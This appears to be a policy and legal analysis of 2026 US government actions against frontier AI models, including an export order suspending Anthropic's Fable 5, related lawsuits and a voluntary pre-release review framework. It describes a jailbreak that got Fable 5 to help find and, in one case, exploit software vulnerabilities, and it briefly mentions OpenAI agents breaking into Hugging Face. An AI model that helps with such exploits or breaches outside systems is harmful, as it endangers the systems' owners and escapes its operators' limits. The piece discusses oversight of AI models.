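India and New York each dropped a rule before enforcing it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which had no rule on the release of AI models, used its power over exports to take an Anthropic model off the market. Anthropic negotiated over the order, while its customer Legion LegalTech sued. During the same weeks Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over a different measure. Letters, court rulings and company statements establish the sequence of events, but the talks were private, so the reasons for the settlement are partly guesswork.

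### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. The US government had helped to test Fable 5 before it issued the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the model's safeguards.

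| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Before 12 June | Officials reportedly ask Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw it |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes a licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the department |
| 23 June | Legion sues the government |
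| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order lasted 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back on the 19th.

The claim that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model comes from the government's side and from press reports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic did not mention a request in its statements of 12 and 30 June. If there was a request, the government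 turned to its legal powers after an informal approach failed.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Amodei an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single firm without public rulemaking. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

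The order, which officials justified on security grounds, reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute, an allied government's body, lost access while it was still testing the models for safety.

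### Two accounts of the safeguard flaw

The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had found and reported one that got Fable 5 to help find software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it was not an obvious opponent.

Sacks called the flaw grave. He said that it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick gave a related reason in his letter, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not set out the evidence for this.

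Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. That statement left out that, in one case, Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reported this on 30 June and said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

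If that comparison is right, removing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from the reported technique, because attackers could use other models. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the cases in Amazon's report. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials could reasonably have worried that a narrow bypass would lead someone to a broader one. Anthropic answered that nobody had yet found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities, and that no developer could promise complete resistance.

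The government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the issue with the White House. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards were too weak for the models to stay on the market.

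### How use of a model became an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers reconstruct the department's theory. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both analyze it. For the order to be lawful, each of these steps had to hold:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department treated the two models as technology of that kind.
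2. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it tell a firm that it needs a licence for an item that might be diverted to military-intelligence users in certain countries.
3. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This is how an export order could apply to an engineer at Anthropic's own offices.
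4. Sending questions to a model on Anthropic's servers, and getting answers back, had to count as receiving the controlled technology.

Most of the doubt is about whether using a hosted model is an export at all. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. The bureau added in a 2016 rule that merely being able to access technology does not count as a release, because the technology has not been revealed. Fable users see the model's answers but not its parameters or code.

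The House also seemed to think the department lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The vote is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that is only in doubt. But together with the bureau's own opinions, it makes the department's reading hard to defend.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation from its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy from older software. The regulations exclude compiled code from the deemed export rule, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers a release.

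Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests another possible legal basis for the order. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including their answers about cooking or tax. To justify that, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

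A model's parameters fit the regulations best, since anyone who has them can run the model. But the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use Fable 5, so a control on the parameters alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some who were needed to repair the flaw.

The order's scope raised a separate problem because Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in every country. Commerce could have argued that a narrower order would not work because a hostile agency can open an account through a third country. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for finding a risk, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

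Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein concluded that the legal framework was plausible on its face. The later Harvard essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement deserves more weight because its writers knew which provisions the department had cited.

A challenger would still have faced limits on judicial review, as Phil Karn did in his encryption case. The 2018 statute exempts most Commerce actions under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A plaintiff would probably have had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that an order was arbitrary.

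### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic and officials talked daily after the shutdown, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and their foreign employees. It did not cover Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick also kept the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

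Four days later he withdrew the order for both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks they "now presented". The word "now" let the department end the order without admitting that issuing it had been a mistake.

Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. An older model answered the blocked requests. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced customers too.

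The company also announced four commitments:

- It would give designated officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release.
- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
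- It would work with officials and other developers on a voluntary standard for the industry.

These terms look modest. Anthropic says it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and the commitments combined that work with new proposals. It never accepted that the flaw justified a recall, and it kept asking for a review process set out in statute. It later developed that proposal into a draft bill.

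Lutnick's letter of 26 June recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) pointed out that he did not elaborate. The concession could be larger than it looks, because it could mean that Anthropic will not release a model over an official's objection, rather than just give early notice of one. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was also unclear, when the order ended, which changes had persuaded the department. Another developer could not tell from the public record what it would have to do in the same position.

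Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the dispute ended through private talks, a partial exemption and a withdrawal. Part of the reason may be who reviews applications. Kessler told the House committee that export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, while is-informed letters don't need their formal sign-off. An application would have given a say to the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court. This is the clearest case in the episode of private negotiation displacing a formal procedure, although that procedure was designed for export licences, not for reviewing AI models.

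### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion had no part in those talks. It said it "instantaneously" lost the newest tool at the centre of its development work, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. Legion called the harm existential because competitors would gain ground that it could not win back.

Legion's complaint argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also relied on its contractual right to use Fable 5. It further argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the government may not restrict under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. This claim was unlikely to succeed because Lutnick had not cited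 that act, but it raised the same free speech concern as the encryption cases.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It had dropped its claims by 7 July, as Sawicki reported, so the court never considered whether using a hosted model is an export.

Legion might have argued that the case was not moot, because Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the requirements days before he withdrew them. But once Legion had its tools back, it had little to gain from paying lawyers to establish a principle. Anthropic, which would have gained more from a ruling, was not a party.

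### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over a contract. In the fall of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

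| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims, 27 August | The Pentagon won 2–1, 25 September |
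| Effect | Permanent injunction against the government's broader measures | Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of covered defence work |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. But she held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk.

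The government's own documents weakened its case. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures. One of the stated reasons was that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. The day after the formal designation, the memorandum's author told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

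In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached a different result a month later. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas held that such training could count as "manipulating" a product under the 2018 Act, whatever the company's motive. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

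The wording of the statutes explains part of the split, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out, but the two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, and on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Nine months after it first sued, Anthropic had got the broader measures lifted but was still shut out of the defence work that the second statute covers.

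### Why Anthropic settled one dispute and litigated the other

By mid-June the government considered Anthropic too dangerous for government use and its models too dangerous for foreigners, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed. While Anthropic's staff were negotiating with Commerce over the export order, the company filed another petition against the Pentagon over its designation, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

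The slowness of courts does not fully explain why Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department instead of suing. Those talks took 18 days. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures on 9 March, it had a preliminary injunction by 26 March, 17 days later. A lawsuit filed on 15 June might have brought relief just as soon, if Anthropic had won.

Anthropic's chances in court were probably worse than in the Pentagon dispute, though. In that case, Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company on social media while announcing the punishment, which gave Lin direct evidence of their motives. Lutnick's letter contained no insults, cited two legal provisions and invoked foreign military intelligence, a subject on which judges often defer to the government. The bar on ordinary judicial review would have made a suit even harder.

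Commerce and the Pentagon also set different terms for a deal. Commerce wanted stronger safeguards and closer cooperation, which Anthropic could provide without compromising its principles, while the Pentagon wanted it to drop two restrictions that the company described as essential to its purpose.

Bove adds a financial motive. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, and investors would not like a company whose main product the government could switch off at will. Anthropic told the California court that the Pentagon's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But those measures left Claude on sale to most customers, while the Commerce order immediately stopped all sales of the newest model.

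### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how much the timing of revenue can matter. All the figures are invented. A government order halts sales of a product on its first day, and the product would otherwise have earned $600 million. The developer has two options:

- A deal brings the product back after half a month, but the concessions cost 10% of all later revenue.
- A lawsuit costs $2 million and has a 40% chance of an injunction after one month, with no concessions. If the court refuses, the developer makes the same deal half a month later.

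The first product is a frontier model that rivals soon overtake. It would earn $180 million in its first month, then $150 million, $110 million, $80 million, $50 million and $30 million. The second is a service that would earn $10 million a month for five years.

| Outcome, in millions of dollars | Frontier model | Steady service |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at once | 459 | 535.5 |
| Lawsuit succeeds | 418 | 588 |
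| Lawsuit fails, then a deal | 308.5 | 524.5 |
| Average result of suing | 352.3 | 549.9 |

If the developer of the frontier model settles, it loses half a month of sales, worth $90 million, which leaves $510 million. The concessions reduce that to $459 million. If it sues and wins, it avoids the concessions but loses the whole first month of sales, which leaves $420 million before legal costs. It should therefore settle even if it is certain to win.

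The steady service loses $10 million by waiting a month, while the concessions would cost it almost $60 million over five years. It does better by suing unless its chance of winning is below about 17%.

The two products earn the same total under the same law and deal terms. Commerce's order resembled the first case. The Pentagon's measures were closer to the second, because they threatened years of government business, and a reputation for being untrustworthy would have outlasted any one model.

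The calculation leaves out several factors. A firm can sue and negotiate at the same time, and a credible lawsuit may improve the terms it is offered. Suing may also anger the officials who will test its next model. A court victory has some value as a precedent, but rival developers benefit from it without paying for the lawsuit, so any one developer is less likely to bring the case that settles the law.

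Unlike a developer, a customer like Legion had no safeguard to improve and no future model to offer for testing. It therefore had nothing to bargain with and could only sue or wait.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, before the order ended, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked him to name every legal authority he relied on and to explain the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria.

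One of the members' questions was whether Commerce had followed the 2018 statute, which provides for consultation between agencies and public notice when the department identifies an emerging technology. At the July hearing, Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That answer covers the bureau's handling of such letters but does not explain how the department could also rely on a provision that has its own procedure.

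Members of both parties were critical at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler expected further rules on releases but doubted that more regulation would improve security. For now, he pointed to Executive Order 14409, the June order calling for a voluntary review.

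Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

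## Voluntary federal review and the release of GPT-5.6

The voluntary system that Bera and Kessler discussed grew out of testing agreements between AI developers and the Commerce Department. Within a few months, officials were influencing who could use a new model and when, although no statute required developers to take part. The evidence is again a sequence of events, and much of it comes from anonymous sources because the government has not published the framework it now uses.

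### The testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes the testing. Developers often provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. The announcement mentions research and "voluntary product improvements", but no power to delay a release.

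The administration took office promising to free AI developers from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the administration's change of course to models that could find software flaws unusually quickly. The first was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public over safety concerns.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

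President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had telephoned the President that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American developers and help China catch up. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the draft and OpenAI supported it, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

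Press accounts of the draft differ on how demanding it was. Axios reported the day before that developers would share models at least 90 days before public release, which sounds like a compulsory minimum. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces a leaked version in which the review was voluntary and would have lasted "up to 90 days", with a clause that ruled out reading it as a licensing requirement. Either the early reports were imprecise or the drafters softened the wording in the last days.

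Ninety days would still have been a long time given how often developers were releasing models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, pointed out that they had recently released six in three months. If all six had been reviewed, officials would have had about six models under review at any time with a 90-day period, and about two with a 30-day period.

Trump signed a new version on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Its section on frontier models is almost identical to the leaked draft's, except that the calls to the President had cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. The new version also gave the Commerce Secretary a consulting role, where the draft had named only the director of NIST.

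### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
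2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the third step are counted back from the model's release to the partners, though many summaries say they are counted back from public release. If a developer gives the government access on 1 September and the review takes the full 30 days, the partners get the model on 1 October. The order does not limit how long they can have it before the public does, so a model could stay off the public market for much longer than 30 days without anyone exceeding the period in the order.

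The choice of the NSA affects developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that companies may not know in advance whether a model will meet a classified threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Foreign developers may also hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency, or their governments may object.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic without contradicting the wording of Section 3.

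Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer could not sue if a review exceeded the 30-day limit. Officials have to meet the limit only if their superiors insist on it, much like OIRA's deadlines for reviewing regulations.

The order also left open what officials should do about a model they consider dangerous, a gap that The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) had reported in the draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further weaknesses: major developers might decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and the collected details of models and vulnerabilities could become a target for hackers.

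### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready before the framework. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. He spoke with Lutnick on 24 June about getting other agencies' agreement.

By the next day, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

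The results of OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version found bugs in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. It therefore stayed below the "critical" level in OpenAI's internal safety policy. The company acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

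On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. The company said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

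CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, and it released the model that day, 13 days after the preview began.

### Whether the government cleared the release

OpenAI wrote that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", while Axios reported that the government had approved them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company supplied names and the government gave feedback. The article also reports that customers had to be cleared before they got access.

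The disagreement became public in July, when Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the general release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

The official's answer seems legally correct, since no statute or regulation barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But it is less convincing as a description of the company's choices. OpenAI said it disliked the terms but accepted them, two weeks after Commerce had forced a rival's models off the market. It also said that officials supported a wider launch if the extra testing raised no concerns, which sounds like a conditional approval.

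OpenAI had its own reasons to go slowly. It wanted outside experts to keep attacking the safeguards during the preview, and it used the period to measure how often they blocked legitimate work. Some of the 13-day wait might have happened anyway, but nothing in OpenAI's statement suggests that it would have chosen a list of 20 customers vetted by officials.

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. It had the main practical effect of a licence, since the company waited, although it was not legally a licence. For customers outside the group of 20, it was in one respect worse than a licence, because they could not apply or appeal.

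GPT-5.6 fits the displacement claim poorly because there was not yet a formal review for the bargaining to displace. The framework that officials completed in August was supposed to establish one.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only participating companies are supposed to see the framework.

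What outsiders know comes mostly from people briefed at those meetings, whom Axios interviewed:

| Subject | Reported content | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks | Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition |
| When to submit | As close to public release as possible | What starts the 30 days |
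| Who reviews | Officials from several offices | Who has the last word |
| Security | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model | Who pays for it |
| The developer's staff | Limited access to the model during the review | How limited, and whether research may continue |
| Trusted partners | Early access before the public | Who qualifies, and whether allied governments can |

The reported definition does not quite match the order. The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. A developer whose model is weak at hacking but strong in biology would have to ask officials which definition applies.

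Testers want a nearly finished model because they would learn little from an early version about the product people will use. But when a developer submits a finished model, each day of review delays the launch. Limiting staff access adds to the burden on a company that uses its newest model to write code or run experiments. It also has a safety benefit, because it restricts internal use, which the EU's strictest duties may not cover.

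These costs give developers a reason to settle as much as possible before the 30 days begin. OpenAI's month of private previews resembles the informal reviews at OIRA. If the practice continues, a published average review time would understate how long officials had been involved.

No such figure is likely to appear soon. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified, but she objects that the government has also hidden the procedure. Export rules have long used public thresholds, such as the key length of an encryption product, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. She would limit reviewers to five outcomes, from "proceed" to a restriction under a named legal power, and require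 annual statistics on how many models they examined.

### Open-weight models and smaller firms

According to Axios' sources, the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, the Daily Signal reported, so the exclusion may not last.

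A voluntary review would do little about the open models that worry Washington most, which come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot. One source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the same article, said any limits on the use of Chinese models were a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

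The exclusion lets American developers avoid review by releasing a model's weights openly. That would be an expensive way to escape a 30-day delay, because anyone could then run the model without paying the developer. The exclusion is more likely to matter to firms that already planned an open release and to firms close to the frontier that have not decided whether to make one.

Some open-model developers are nevertheless unhappy about being left out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that they fear customers will prefer closed models that the government has examined. Others think lighter treatment will help companies that are trying to catch up. Both effects are possible, since a bank choosing a supplier may value an official check, while a start-up may care more about launching a month earlier.

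The early-access lists more plainly disadvantage the firms left off them. A security firm that gets a model weeks before its competitors can find and fix flaws that they cannot yet see, and there are no published criteria for qualifying. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in August and called the selection an industrial policy without accountability.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' products and leave Congress to write laws without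 knowing how the existing review worked.

### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI submitted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to the government before releasing it on 3 September. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's critical level for cyber capability, meaning it could, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. Altman noted that the review was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it", and called it a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

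Astra also had a staged release. It went first to a limited set of business customers, including members of OpenAI's security programme, and OpenAI promised it to other paying users within days. OpenAI's stated reasons included the computing power that such a large model needs. The company had also delayed the launch to add safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. When reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, how the government's process worked, he said he did not want to misstate anything (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

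OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6, yet Astra's release caused no public argument with the government. The framework may have made the process more predictable, as OpenAI had hoped in June. Or OpenAI may have known by then what officials wanted and made the concessions before announcing anything. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the launch would look equally smooth either way. They also cannot check whether other developers get the same treatment, because the government has withheld its messages to those developers.

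### When pressure becomes coercion

The First Amendment allows officials to persuade a private company but not to threaten it in order to suppress speech. The leading early case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it recommended prosecutions, and a police officer later visited one of them to ask what he had done about the list. The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that distributors were free to ignore the notices, finding that they had no realistic choice. It held that the commission was running an informal system of prior restraint without the safeguards a formal one would need.

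The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that these facts, if true, amounted to unlawful coercion. They asked whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct as a threat of punishment, and pointed to four factors that lower courts had used, none of which is decisive alone.

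| Consideration | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The official's wording and tone | The White House made a request, and both sides describe cooperation |
| Power over the company | Commerce had just used its export powers against Anthropic |
| Whether the company felt threatened | OpenAI called its choice the "strongest path to broader availability" |
| Mention of bad consequences | None is public from the June talks |

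OpenAI's best evidence would be the second consideration, because a company can notice what has happened to its closest rival without being explicitly threatened. Kessler came closer to an explicit threat in July, when he told Congress that the bureau had tools to use if developers did not come forward. But he was answering a legislator's question about future models, not talking to OpenAI, and OpenAI's phone calls with officials remain private.

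A developer would also have to show that officials were suppressing speech. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, as the encryption cases showed. The NRA alleged that Vullo had punished it for its opinions, while the officials who called OpenAI were worried about hacking. *Bantam Books* would help a developer more than the NRA's case, because the Court objected to the commission's informal procedure as well as its choice of books. The claim would be much stronger if officials used the review to object to a model's political answers.

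### Why no developer has tested the doctrine

No developer is publicly known to have sued over a request to delay or limit a release. Anthropic won a First Amendment ruling in California against the Pentagon's measures, but that case concerned punishment for the company's public criticism, not pressure to hold back a model.

The GPT-5.6 preview was probably too short to be worth a lawsuit, since it ended in less time than Anthropic had needed to get its first injunction against the Pentagon. Winning a suit after the preview ended might bring little. When the NRA's case against Vullo returned to the lower courts, an appeals court held in 2025 that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

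To sue, OpenAI would also have to contradict its public statements that it was cooperating by choice, and a judge would cite them against it. If it refused a request instead of suing, it might provoke a formal export order, as Anthropic reportedly did.

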